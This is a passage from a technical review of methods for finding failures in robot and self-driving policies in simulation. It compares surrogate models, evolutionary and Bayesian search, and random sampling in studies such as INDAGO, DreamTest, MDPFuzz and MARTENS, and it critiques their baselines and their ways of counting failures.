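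Testers are also applying these methods to walking robots. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) connects Surrealist and Aerialist, two open-source tools originally built for drones, to the simulator of ANYmal, a four-legged industrial robot. Surrealist generates tests by changing the number, size, shape and position of the obstacles, and Aerialist runs them. A random baseline would be easy to add, since a random generator could replace Surrealist without changing anything else.

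### What a second study of surrogates found

Nejati and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on search methods with surrogates, four of them from their own groups. Eight of the methods used the surrogate to estimate fitness, three to guide where new tests go, and three to pick which tests to keep or start from. The papers that measured efficiency compared searches with and without a surrogate, usually over only 10 to 30 repetitions. That comparison isolates the surrogate's contribution, but when both searches are evolutionary, it doesn't show whether either one beats random sampling.

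They then repeated an earlier experiment with NSGAII-DT, which adds a decision tree to NSGA-II. The tree divides the parameter space into boxes through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is going faster than 20 km/h. The method fits the tree to the tests run so far, breeds new tests only in the boxes where failures are common, and then refits the tree. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) replaces the tree with a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between passing and failing tests.

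The original experiment tested an emergency braking system with a pedestrian crossing the road. The new one tested a self-parking car with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and had three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts moving. Both experiments used the PreScan simulator and the same mutation and crossover settings, and the two methods had equal time within each experiment.

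| Experiment | Time per search | NSGA-II, distinct failures | NSGAII-DT, distinct failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, emergency braking | 24 hours | 411 | 731 | 1.8 |
| Repeat, self-parking | 5 hours | 639 | 1,733 | 2.7 |

The surrogate helped in both. The repeat's counts are probably totals for all ten searches, because one search had time for only about 950 simulations. If so, about 18% of NSGAII-DT's tests failed, compared with 7% for NSGA-II. But without a random baseline, we can't tell how good either figure is. Running 950 uniform random simulations over the three parameters would have been enough to estimate the base failure rate to within a percentage point or two.

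The definition of "distinct" also favours NSGAII-DT. Two failures count as distinct if they differ in any parameter by any amount, so changing the pedestrian's start time by a hundredth of a second creates a new one. A method that breeds new tests in a region full of failures will collect many such near-copies. Nejati and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to a stricter definition that requires a minimum difference in several parameters, although the tester then has to choose the minimum.

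NSGAII-DT showed less benefit on other measures. In both experiments it led early on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a Pareto front dominates, but the lead shrank, and in the repeat it had disappeared after five hours. NSGAII-DT also spread its tests more evenly along the front in the original, but the two methods were about equal in the repeat. The evidence therefore supports the claim that NSGAII-DT starts faster and finds more failures, but not that it ends with a better set of trade-offs.

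Their second study followed the ARCH-COMP entrant ARIsTEO through three years of the competition. Most results stayed about the same, but four changed completely, each time because of the setup.

| Requirement, fixed input format | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: one gap keeps recovering to 8 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 | The 2020 formula had two cars the wrong way round, and the simulation was too short |
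| Fuel control with its own throttle range | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Wrong range in 2020, inputs in the wrong order in 2021 |
| Magnet: position follows a set course | Not included | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 | The 2021 range belonged to another requirement |
| Steam condenser | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Different simulation length and number of input pieces |

A mistake in the setup could change the success rate from 100% to 0%, a larger change than any surrogate in the study produced. In each row, for at least one of the years with a 100% success rate, the first failure took one run on average. A random baseline would have exposed those cases, because random sampling would also have found a failure immediately.

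### Why the worst failures are not all the failures

Testers who want to know where a policy is unsafe need failures from every part of the failing region. A Pareto search has a different goal, as the self-parking car shows. Its two objectives are to bring the car as close as possible to the pedestrian and to have it moving as fast as possible at that moment. Consider three tests:

| Test | Smallest distance | Car's speed at that moment | Result |
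|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 20 km/h | Collision |
| B | 0 m | 40 km/h | Collision |
| C | 0.5 m | 50 km/h | Near miss |

B dominates A because it is just as close and faster, but neither B nor C dominates the other. The search is therefore likely to drop A, which is a real collision, and breed from C, which is a pass. The tester still has A on record, but the search stops exploring the conditions around it, even though slow collisions may have a different cause from fast ones.

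NSGA-II's preference for well-spaced tests doesn't solve this, because it measures spacing by score, not by parameters. Two collisions at 40 km/h, one with a walking pedestrian and one with a running pedestrian, have identical scores, so NSGA-II treats one as redundant. AmbieGen's second objective compares parameters, but only between each test and its parent, so children of different parents can still be alike.

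An evolutionary search could find many more failures than random sampling yet cover much less of the failing region. Suppose 4% of the parameter space fails, and that this failing region is divided into 16 equal cells. In 1,000 uniform random runs, about 40 fail, or 2.5 per cell on average. The chance that a given cell gets none is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, so random sampling would typically find failures in 14 or 15 of the 16 cells. If an evolutionary search finds 700 failures, all in the four cells with the highest speeds, it finds about 17 times as many failures but covers only a quarter of the failing region.

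This advantage for random sampling disappears when failures are rare. If only 0.04% of the space contains failures, 1,000 random runs will most likely find none, and four cells out of 16 would be an excellent result. The tester can also combine the methods by using some of the budget for random runs, then evolving new tests from the failures those runs find, one cell at a time.

On AmbieGen's road-generation task, random search found fewer failures than AmbieGen, but Humeniuk and colleagues found no significant difference in how varied the two methods' failures were, even though AmbieGen explicitly rewards variety. Both methods kept the roads that scored highest on the same low-compute model, so we can infer little from this about plain uniform sampling.

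Pareto search does well when the tester wants the Pareto front itself, meaning the set of best trade-offs. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that harm a system's performance a lot while changing its input as little as possible. Its method recovered the best trade-offs faster than random search, with an average recall over the search of 0.704 compared with 0.510. A greedy search that followed a single combined score reached 0.557. Random search tried every combination exactly once, so its recall should rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5, which matches the result. Pareto search helped when there were many different trade-offs to find. Recall counts only failures on the front, so it doesn't show whether *TESTNAV* would also cover a failing region better.

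### When evolution needs more runs than a Gaussian process

Evolutionary search usually needs more runs than a GP when there are few parameters and the margin is smooth, because it uses only the ranking of its test results. In the driving simulators, BO did better than a genetic algorithm on the three-obstacle course and in AdvSim, where the genetic algorithm had far more runs.

With hundreds of parameters, a GP loses most of this advantage. In the KING experiments, CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and BO caused collisions about equally often. Evolutionary search might need fewer runs than BO when a test has a variable number of pieces or many invalid neighbours, as roads do. An ordinary GP has no natural way to measure the distance between a road with five bends and one with fifteen. None of the comparisons above tests this directly, so evolutionary search's advantage in such cases is a reasonable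 guess.

The choice between evolutionary search and Bayesian optimization often depends on how long each simulation takes. *Search-Based Test Generation for Autonomous Systems*, a tutorial that uses AmbieGen, has an example with up to three box-shaped obstacles. The number of boxes and six values for each box make 19 parameters, and one simulation takes about two minutes. A single generation of 100 tests would take over three hours on one machine, and Bayesian optimization with a GP could finish a 100-run search in that time. If a simulation took 14 milliseconds, as on AmbieGen's simplified car, evolutionary search could run 100,000 tests in under half an hour, and an ordinary GP would be far too slow for that many tests.

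## Do neural surrogates find more failures of trained agents?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning fails many times before it succeeds, and the training software can log every failure. A neural surrogate can learn from that log and guide the search from the first test, whereas BO and evolutionary search usually begin with random tests. The best neural surrogates found several times as many failures as random sampling in the same number of simulator runs, and in one case thousands of times as many. But those run counts exclude the training episodes, and some earlier results include failures already in the log.

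### Learning from the agent's earlier failures

While the agent trains, the software logs the environment parameters of every episode (one attempt at the task) and whether the agent failed. The tester then trains the surrogate on this log, uses it to score new tests or search for them, and simulates the trained agent only on the tests with the highest scores.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for agents that almost never fail. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet, typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. Running the finished agent 300,000 times would produce only about three failures, too few to train a network. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the training log contains many more examples of failure. The network is also given the stage of training each episode came from, which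 lets it make predictions for the finished agent.

The approach works only if the early and finished agents fail under similar conditions. Uesato and colleagues explain why with a simple case in which the chance of failure is a product:

f(w, θ) = g(w) · h(θ)

Here g(w) is how difficult the test conditions are and h(θ) is how weak that version of the agent is. If the early versions fail 100 times as often, the log has 100 times as many failures to learn g from. The network may estimate h badly, but this doesn't affect the search, because h multiplies every test's score by the same number and so doesn't change their order.

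Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by drawing a batch of random starting conditions, simulating the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeating until the agent failed. They tested five agents on each of two tasks, the humanoid and a racing simulator called TORCS. For random sampling, they drew from each task's usual starting conditions. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure.

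| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying training failures, latest first | No usable failures | 10,000 |
| Learned failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median gain over random | 198 | 3,100 |

These are the largest gains over random sampling in any comparison so far, and they were possible only because failures were rare. On the humanoid, about 97% of the tests the network selected still passed.

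The method was also faster. Random sampling took an average of 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the predictor took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, making the whole process 61 times faster. On the driving task it was 27 times faster.

If the finished agent fails in a way its earlier versions never did, the network may miss it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling alongside the network, which takes at most twice as much computation as random sampling alone.

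### INDAGO searches for tests instead of picking from a batch

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) replaced the random batch with a search. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small network on the log after discarding the earliest episodes, in which the agent acts almost at random and fails everywhere. It then searches for tests with a high predicted chance of failure, using either a genetic algorithm or hill climbing, which makes small changes to one test and keeps those that raise the predicted chance.

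The search can start from random tests or from failures in the log. INDAGO can also use the network's gradient to choose which parameter to change. For example, if the car's starting angle has the strongest effect on the predicted failure, the search changes that angle.

Biagiola and Tonella tested agents on three tasks: parking a car, making a humanoid walk, and driving around generated tracks in the DonkeyCar simulator. They generated 100 tests with each method and repeated the experiment ten times. The humanoid and driving simulators aren't fully repeatable, so they ran each test on those tasks ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. The methods in both INDAGO rows use the gradient and start from logged failures.

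| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a large random batch (Uesato and colleagues' method) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying logged failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Both versions of INDAGO found more failures than random sampling on every task. On parking, however, both did worse than rerunning tests the agent had failed during training, which requires no network or search.

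The 42 driving failures are also less impressive because nearly all of them were of the same kind. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by the car's path and measured how evenly they were spread across the groups, from 0% (all in one group) to 100% (perfectly even). The genetic algorithm scored 13% and hill climbing scored 87%, so they recommend hill climbing, although it found fewer failures.

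INDAGO also worked when the logged failures were of little use. Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents under easier conditions, so that replaying the training failures exposed few weaknesses, and started every search from random tests. They also tried a network that replaces the pass-or-fail prediction with a predicted safety margin, such as how far the car strays from the centre of the track.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
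|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replaying logged failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| INDAGO, predicting pass or fail | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| INDAGO, predicting a margin | 3 | 12 | 10 |

This is better evidence for the surrogate than the first experiment because the searches couldn't start from known failures. The margin helped on the humanoid and driving tasks, where the log could record near misses. On the parking task, the margin was based on how long the agent took, and a long episode may just mean that the car started far from its space.

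*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) introduces INDAGO-NEXUS, which extends INDAGO with a second search objective that rewards tests for differing from one another.

### Replayed failures and stale labels

A search that starts from known failures may return the same ones, so *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only novel failures. A test counts if the finished agent fails it and no logged failure has the same parameters, rounded to four decimal places.

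This can change the results a lot. In one of their experiments on DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of logged failures and only 3.8 were novel. The driving result of 42 failures in 100 tests came from a similar search, and Biagiola and Tonella didn't report how many of those failures were copies. When Xu and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm with INDAGO's type of network on DonkeyCar, it found only 0.4 novel failures in 50 tests. Copying probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, but not all of it, because they used different logs and settings.

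Excluding exact copies still leaves near-copies, the same problem as in the NSGAII-DT counts, so Xu and colleagues also group the failures by behaviour.

The logs' second problem is stale labels, meaning that later training may have fixed a failure the log recorded. Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged tests with the finished agents. Some of the figures below are calculated from their results.

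| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged episodes | 5,099 | 12,000 | 5,779 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Share of logged failures that passed when rerun | About 60% | About 59% | About 38% |
| Failure rate when rerun | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

More than half of the tests recorded as failures on parking and the humanoid now passed. The overall failure rates changed less because other tests that had passed now failed. On the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. Further training is unlikely to have made the agent worse on so many tests, so much of the change may be random variation between runs.

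Stale labels can make a surrogate look more accurate than it is, because correctly predicting an old failure counts as a success even if the finished agent would pass that test. This may have happened with INDAGO's humanoid network. Of the held-out log entries it predicted as failures, 62% were failures. But when Biagiola and Tonella used it to pick the most dangerous tests from large random batches, the finished agent failed only about 1 in 100 of them. The stricter rule for counting failures may explain part of the gap.

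In Xu and colleagues' experiments, correcting the labels had a fairly small effect on accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of real failures among the top-ranked tests as one moves down the ranking. A random ranking scores the same as the failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1. The score of INDAGO's type of network fell from 0.074 to 0.061 on parking, hardly changed on the humanoid and rose slightly on DonkeyCar. Copied failures therefore seem to be the more serious problem for earlier failure counts.

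### DreamTest predicts the whole episode

INDAGO's network predicts pass or fail directly from the environment parameters. DreamTest, developed by Xu and colleagues, predicts what happens during the episode. It uses a world model, a neural network that learns how a situation changes from one moment to the next, so the training log must include the agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step as well as the result.

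To score a new test, DreamTest converts the environment parameters into a starting state. At each step, it predicts the agent's next action and the state that follows, without running the simulator or the agent. It also predicts the chance that the episode ends at that step and, if it does, the chance that it is a failure. Each predicted episode includes some randomness, so DreamTest produces several for the same test and averages the results.

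In words, the score is the predicted chance of failure at each step, weighted by the chance that the episode ends at that step. As a formula:

s(w) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ Sₖ,ₜ₋₁ · eₖ,ₜ · fₖ,ₜ

where K is the number of predicted episodes, eₖ,ₜ is the chance that episode k ends at step t if it has lasted that long, fₖ,ₜ is the chance of failure if it ends there, and Sₖ,ₜ₋₁ is the chance that it hasn't ended earlier:

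Sₖ,ₜ₋₁ = (1 − eₖ,₁)(1 − eₖ,₂) … (1 − eₖ,ₜ₋₁)

Suppose a predicted episode has three steps:

| Step | Chance of ending here, if still running | Chance of reaching this step and ending here | Chance of failure if it ends here | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

The episode's score is 0.56. If DreamTest stops predicting before the episode is certain to have ended, it assigns the remaining probability to the last step. The score isn't a reliable estimate of the probability of failure, partly because the training data contain extra copies of failures, so Xu and colleagues use it only to rank tests.

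Predicting the steps of an episode raised the ranking score substantially on DonkeyCar. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from its representation of the test, without predicting the steps in between, the score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 on parking. It barely changed on the humanoid, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall.

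### How many new failures did each method find?

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five other surrogates on parking, the humanoid and DonkeyCar. One of them was kriging, another name for a GP. They combined each surrogate with up to three ways of choosing tests:

- Ranking scores 3,000 candidate tests and simulates the top ones.
- The genetic algorithm starts from logged failures.
- Hill climbing also starts from logged failures, and works only with DreamTest and INDAGO's type of network.

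Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulated tests and repeated each experiment ten times. They tried each surrogate as a single model and as an ensemble, which averages the scores of ten models. The table gives the mean number of novel failures.

| Method | Parking (d = 24) | Humanoid (d = 47) | DonkeyCar (d = 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ten models, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
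| Best other surrogate, ten models | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, one model, best search | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best other surrogate, one model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Kriging, ten models, ranking | 1.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Kriging, one model, ranking | 1.2 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Random sampling | 0.5 | At most about 4 | Under 1 |
| Replaying logged failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On parking, DreamTest found 29 times as many failures as random sampling. That ratio is imprecise because random sampling found only about five failures in 500 tests. The true failure rate under random sampling could be from 0.3% to 2.3%, which would put the ratio between about 12 and 90. On the humanoid, DreamTest found at least 5 times as many failures.

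The lead over the best other surrogate was smaller, at 29% on parking, 79% on DonkeyCar and 22% on the humanoid, where the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging ten models mattered about as much as using a world model. On parking, averaging ten of INDAGO's networks found 11.2 failures with the genetic algorithm, slightly more than the 10.2 found with a single DreamTest model.

The top row also uses the best search for each task, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. Hill climbing was best on parking, but on DonkeyCar it found only 4.7 failures, and the genetic algorithm found 3.8. A tester using ranking for all three tasks would have found 6.6, 21.5 and 12.2 failures. That is still more than any other surrogate found with ranking, but the gain over random sampling on parking would drop from 29 to 13.

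The GP did worse than DreamTest on all three tasks but usually better than random sampling. It found about twice as many failures as random sampling on the humanoid and several times as many on DonkeyCar. On parking, its ensemble found 1.3 failures with ranking and 1.4 with the genetic algorithm, while random sampling found 0.5, though part of that difference could be chance.

These results don't show how well BO would do, because Xu and colleagues fitted the GP once, to 2,000 or 3,000 logged episodes, and didn't update it as new results came in.

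Having a log doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will beat random sampling. One surrogate was an ensemble of radial-basis networks, which predict from a test's distance to a set of reference points. Combined with the genetic algorithm, it found no novel failures on parking, while random sampling found 0.5 on average. With ranking, the same kind of ensemble came closest to DreamTest's results on DonkeyCar.

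### The unexplained DonkeyCar result

If failures are as common in new random tests as in the log, the number of failures random sampling finds in 50 tests should be about 50 times the rerun failure rate. On parking, the rate was 1.4%, so we would expect 0.7 failures, and random sampling found 0.5. On the humanoid, the rate was 6.6%, so we would expect 3.3, which fits the reported limit of about 4. But on DonkeyCar, the rate was 12.8%, so we would expect 6.4, and random sampling found fewer than one.

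The difference is too large to be due to chance. Random sampling ran 500 tests over ten repetitions, and at a 12.8% failure rate it should have found about 64 failures. The best method without a surrogate averaged 0.7 failures per search, so random sampling found at most 7. Outdated labels don't explain the difference either, because the 12.8% comes from rerunning the logged tests with the finished agent.

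The most likely explanation is that the logged tracks are harder than the tracks the random generator produces. DreamTest's results support this. On the humanoid, a single model had a ranking score of 0.198 on the rerun log, and 25% of the tests it picked from a new batch failed. On DonkeyCar, its ranking score was higher, at 0.422, but only 15% of its picks failed. This would make sense if the new DonkeyCar batch contained far fewer failures than its log.

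The earlier INDAGO study also suggests that random DonkeyCar tracks rarely cause failures. About 1 in 100 randomly sampled tracks caused a failure, and after the first 30% of training, the agent failed in only about 2.5% of episodes. These rates don't explain why the tracks in the newer log would be harder. Xu and colleagues don't address the discrepancy, which could also come from a difference in the agent or the simulator settings.

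The size of the gain depends heavily on how often random tests fail. DreamTest found at least 17 times as many failures on DonkeyCar as the random tests Xu and colleagues ran. If random tests actually failed 12.8% of the time, DreamTest would have found only 1.9 times as many, and the best other surrogate would have done about as well as random sampling. Running the finished agent on a few hundred newly generated random tracks would show which failure rate is right.

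### What the training log costs

The 50-test budget doesn't include the 5,099 to 12,000 logged episodes. This is reasonable if the agent is already trained and the log exists, because reusing the log takes no extra simulations. Starting from scratch would take far more than 50 simulations, as the earlier budget formula shows.

Suppose a tester has the finished parking agent but no log, and runs it on 5,099 random tests to create one. At a failure rate of 1%, those tests find about 51 failures. If DreamTest then finds 14.5 more in 50 tests, the total is about 66. Random sampling would find about 51 in the same 5,149 runs, so the gain over random sampling falls from a factor of 29 to 1.3.

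The same applies to the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested. The predictor found a failure in 33 episodes, while random sampling needed about 110,000, but training the agent took nearly 300,000. Anyone who had to produce the training log just for testing would therefore find the first failure sooner by sampling at random.

Some robot policies come without a useful training log. Biagiola and Tonella point out that supervised learning doesn't produce one, because the agent learns from an existing dataset instead of acting in an environment. A tester may also receive a finished policy from another company without its training data. DreamTest needs more data than INDAGO because it also uses the details of every step.

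One DreamTest surrogate takes about 20 minutes to train on parking or the humanoid and about an hour on DonkeyCar, so an ensemble of ten, trained one after another, would need about ten hours on DonkeyCar. A ranking search with 50 simulations on DonkeyCar takes less than half an hour, or roughly 30 seconds per test. In those ten hours, random sampling could run about 1,200 tests and find up to 17 failures at the rates Xu and colleagues observed, compared with DreamTest's 12.2. The ensemble becomes more worthwhile if the tester uses it for several searches or if each simulation takes much longer.

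### Guided fuzzing without a training log

Fuzzing tests a program by repeatedly changing inputs that have already produced interesting results. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this to trained agents. It starts with random tests, makes small changes to them, and keeps a changed test if the agent earns less reward than before. It also keeps tests that lead to situations unlike those seen so far, which it identifies with a statistical model. The original study found that this model helped, but didn't compare MDPFuzz with random sampling.

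Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. On one task, the program saved the final state of each run instead of the starting state. As a result, many new tests began when the task was already over. They rewrote the method and compared it with random sampling on seven tasks, giving each method 5,000 tests, including the fuzzers' 1,000 starting tests. They repeated the experiment five times, or three times for the CARLA driving task.

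Guided fuzzing found more failures than random sampling on six of the seven tasks. A simpler version without the model of unfamiliar situations found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more in CARLA, and took less than half the time on most tasks. On CARLA and a navigation task with several agents, random sampling's failures seemed more varied than the fuzzers', which were concentrated in a few groups.

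The exception was the lunar lander, where fuzzing and random sampling did equally well. This task had only two parameters and the lowest failure rate of the seven tasks, about 0.5% of tests. Mazouni and colleagues mapped the failures with 4 million evenly spaced tests and found them clustered, so they expected the fuzzers to do better.

MDPFuzz also did poorly in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. On parking, it found 0.5 failures in 50 tests, the same as random sampling, and the simpler version found 0.7. Fifty tests are probably too few for a method that starts without a log and learns by making small changes.

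### Has anyone replicated INDAGO?

No published study appears to have repeated the full INDAGO experiment with newly trained agents and new logs. The closest is *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology that reused INDAGO's original parking log. It compared INDAGO's trained network with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of possible values for each weight. Over 50 experiments, the Bayesian network found 27.8% more failures, and the failures were more varied. This suggests INDAGO's original network could be improved, but because the thesis used data from the original study, it doesn't independently confirm the advantage over random sampling.

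The DreamTest comparison is a better check because Xu and colleagues are a separate team and excluded copied failures. They ran INDAGO's type of network on the same three kinds of task. In 50 tests, a single network found up to 5.4 novel failures on parking, 11.6 on the humanoid and 5.7 on DonkeyCar, more than random sampling found on each. The DonkeyCar result depends on the unexplained random baseline, but the other two support INDAGO's main claim that a log of past failures helps find new ones.

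## What has been shown for robot manipulation?

There is little controlled evidence for manipulation, meaning grasping, pushing or placing objects with a robot arm. This excludes the two-joint reaching arm on which BO did well, because it never touches an object. At least two studies compared random sampling with a guided search using the same number of runs on the robot under test. One tried GPs and neural surrogates on a learned grasping policy but published those results only as curves averaged over three searches. The other used a genetic algorithm rather than BO on two box-packing robots. The algorithm found 1.5 times as many failures as random sampling on one robot and 1.3 times as many on the other, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Other manipulation studies were designed to test something else, such as how varied the failures are or how well a model predicts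 them.

### Seventy tests of a grasping policy

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of BO against random sampling on a learned manipulation policy. The policy was RT-1-X, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which means it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. RT-1-X had to grasp and lift a drink can in the photorealistic simulator SIMPLER. Nineteen parameters described the scene, including the position of the can, the clutter around it, the camera position and the brightness.

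Each search had 70 runs, starting with 10 random ones and continuing in batches of three. The baselines were random sampling and two methods that fit a Gaussian process (GP). One is the sampler that Sinha and colleagues built for Waymo. The other picks tests with bad predicted results and uses clustering to keep them varied.

The new method uses a neural network as its surrogate, along with a proxy, a more easily available system whose failures resemble those of the target. Here the proxy was a second version of the simulated scene with slightly different visuals. Each round has three steps:

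1. Shortlist candidate tests that lie far from earlier ones or between groups of them.
2. Predict how likely each candidate is to fail, using the network's prediction corrected by proxy results.
3. Divide the likely failures into clusters and run the test nearest the centre of each.

For the correction, take a few points near the candidate. Let a be the network's average prediction at those points and b the proxy's average result there. Let c be the proxy's average over a further set of points nearby. The corrected prediction is:

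a + β(c − b)

where β is larger when the two systems' results are more strongly correlated. If a = 0.5, b = 0.8, c = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the prediction falls to 0.4, because the proxy fails less often in the wider neighbourhood than at the first few points.

Parashar and colleagues (2026) report finding up to twice as many failures as the baselines across their tasks, but the curves for the grasping task don't show a failure count. On a driving task with published numbers, their method found failures in about 32% of its tests, about 1.4 times the 23% rate for random sampling.

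Without its first step, the method did about as well as random sampling on the grasping task. The team attributes this to the scoring, which records only success or failure, so the network depends heavily on the failures in its starting data. Ten pass/fail results are very little to learn from, since even a linear model of 19 parameters has 20 coefficients.

The count of 70 runs also excludes the 110 runs on the proxy, which took about 83 seconds each. Excluding them is fair when the target is a real robot and the proxy is a simulator, but in the grasping task both are simulators. If a run takes about as long in each, random sampling could have used 180 runs on the target. At any failure rate above 39%, 180 random runs would find more than 70 failures on average, which is more than any method can find in 70 runs.

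### Finding a substitute for the margin

The grasping task has no margin, meaning that its score does not measure how narrowly a run succeeded or failed. A can that slips out of the gripper at the last moment gets the same score as a can the arm never reached. Moss and colleagues showed that a GP can still learn from such results, but they did so on toy problems with two parameters and 999 runs.

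A tester could build a margin from the simulator's state, such as the smallest distance between the gripper and the can. Contact makes such margins jump, because a difference of a few millimetres can determine whether the fingers close around the can or knock it over. An ordinary GP would smooth over the jump.

Another option is to ask an expert. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning* (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an expert rates how strongly each result shows each kind of failure. A GP fits these ratings and predicts them for new tests, so a near miss can get partial credit even without a formula for scoring it. The expert can be a person or, according to the paper, a language model.

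The method then chooses tests that should extend the range of known failures. Suppose there is one parameter between 0 and 1, and each failure covers everything within 0.1 of it. A failure at 0.5 covers 0.4 to 0.6. A new test at 0.55 that is certain to fail would add only 0.05 of new coverage. A test at 0.8 with an even chance of failing would add 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. The method would therefore choose 0.8, while an optimizer that maximizes the chance of failure would choose 0.55.

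The manipulation task was Push-T, in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy was a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into a sequence of movements. In simulation, the team compared the coverage rule with random sampling and with an upper confidence bound. The confidence bound concentrated its tests on one small failing area, while the coverage rule spread them along the edge of the failing region. This suggests that the coverage rule finds more varied failures than the confidence bound, but it doesn't show that the rule finds more failures than random sampling.

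On a real UR3E arm, Parashar and colleagues (2025) found failures caused by the arm's joint limits and others caused by gaps in the policy's training data. They repaired one failure by adding better demonstrations.

In an earlier study of the same task, *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) limit the number of trials on the real arm but not the number of simulations. They search an approximate model exhaustively, use the results to design the first hardware trials, and fit a GP that they update with the remaining trials. Limiting only hardware trials makes sense when someone has to reset the table after each one, but the study doesn't show which method is better at searching the simulator.

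### Packing boxes with a genetic algorithm

When a robot relies on a separate vision system, the size of that system's errors can also substitute for the margin. Humeniuk, Reid and colleagues (2024) used this idea in MARTENS, a tool presented in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*. They tested two simulated arms, one with a suction gripper and one with two fingers, that pick three cardboard boxes off a conveyor and place them on a pallet. A neural network finds the boxes in a camera image and a conventional controller moves the arm, so only the vision is learned.

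Each test has ten parameters, made up of two coordinates and a rotation for each box, plus the light level. The fitness that the genetic algorithm tries to raise is, in effect:

F = 0.5 × (largest position error in cm) + 0.5 × (largest rotation error in degrees)

If the network places one box 2 cm off and turns another 4 degrees too far, F is 3, whether or not the arm then completes the task.

Random sampling and the genetic algorithm were each run five times, with up to 220 tests per run. The failure rates below are calculated from the published counts.

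| Robot and method | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Failures despite accurate vision | Passes despite inaccurate vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction, random | 1,093 | 532 | 49% | 22 | 26 |
| Suction, genetic | 1,082 | 794 | 73% | 12 | 45 |
| Two-finger, random | 1,100 | 27 | 2.5% | 18 | 33 |
| Two-finger, genetic | 1,084 | 34 | 3.1% | 22 | 112 |

On the suction robot, the gain was 1.5, which is far too large to be due to chance. No method could have achieved a gain above about 2.1. The first 40 tests of each genetic search were random, so the robot must have failed about 79% of the later ones.

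A gain of about 41 was possible on the two-finger robot, but the genetic algorithm achieved only 1.3. The difference was seven failures, and with counts this small, chance alone would produce a difference of about eight. The paper's headline claim of 25% to 50% more failures therefore depends on one strong result and this weak one.

The last two columns show why the search helped so little on the two-finger robot. It found more vision errors, but most of them were harmless. Fingers closing on a slightly misjudged box probably straighten it, whereas a suction cup holds it at its original angle. Most of the two-finger robot's failures occurred when the vision was accurate, for example because the boxes stood too close together for the gripper to fit between them. The fitness score is a substitute margin that measures only vision errors, so it can't guide the search towards these failures. On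 the suction robot, the genetic algorithm found only 12 failures with accurate vision, while random sampling found 22.

Some of the suction robot's failures may also have occurred because the vision networks were trained on boxes turned by up to 25 degrees, while the tests allowed up to 30. About 42% of random tests would therefore contain a box turned further than any in training. This mismatch can't fully explain the failures, because the two-finger robot's network had it too and rarely caused a failure.

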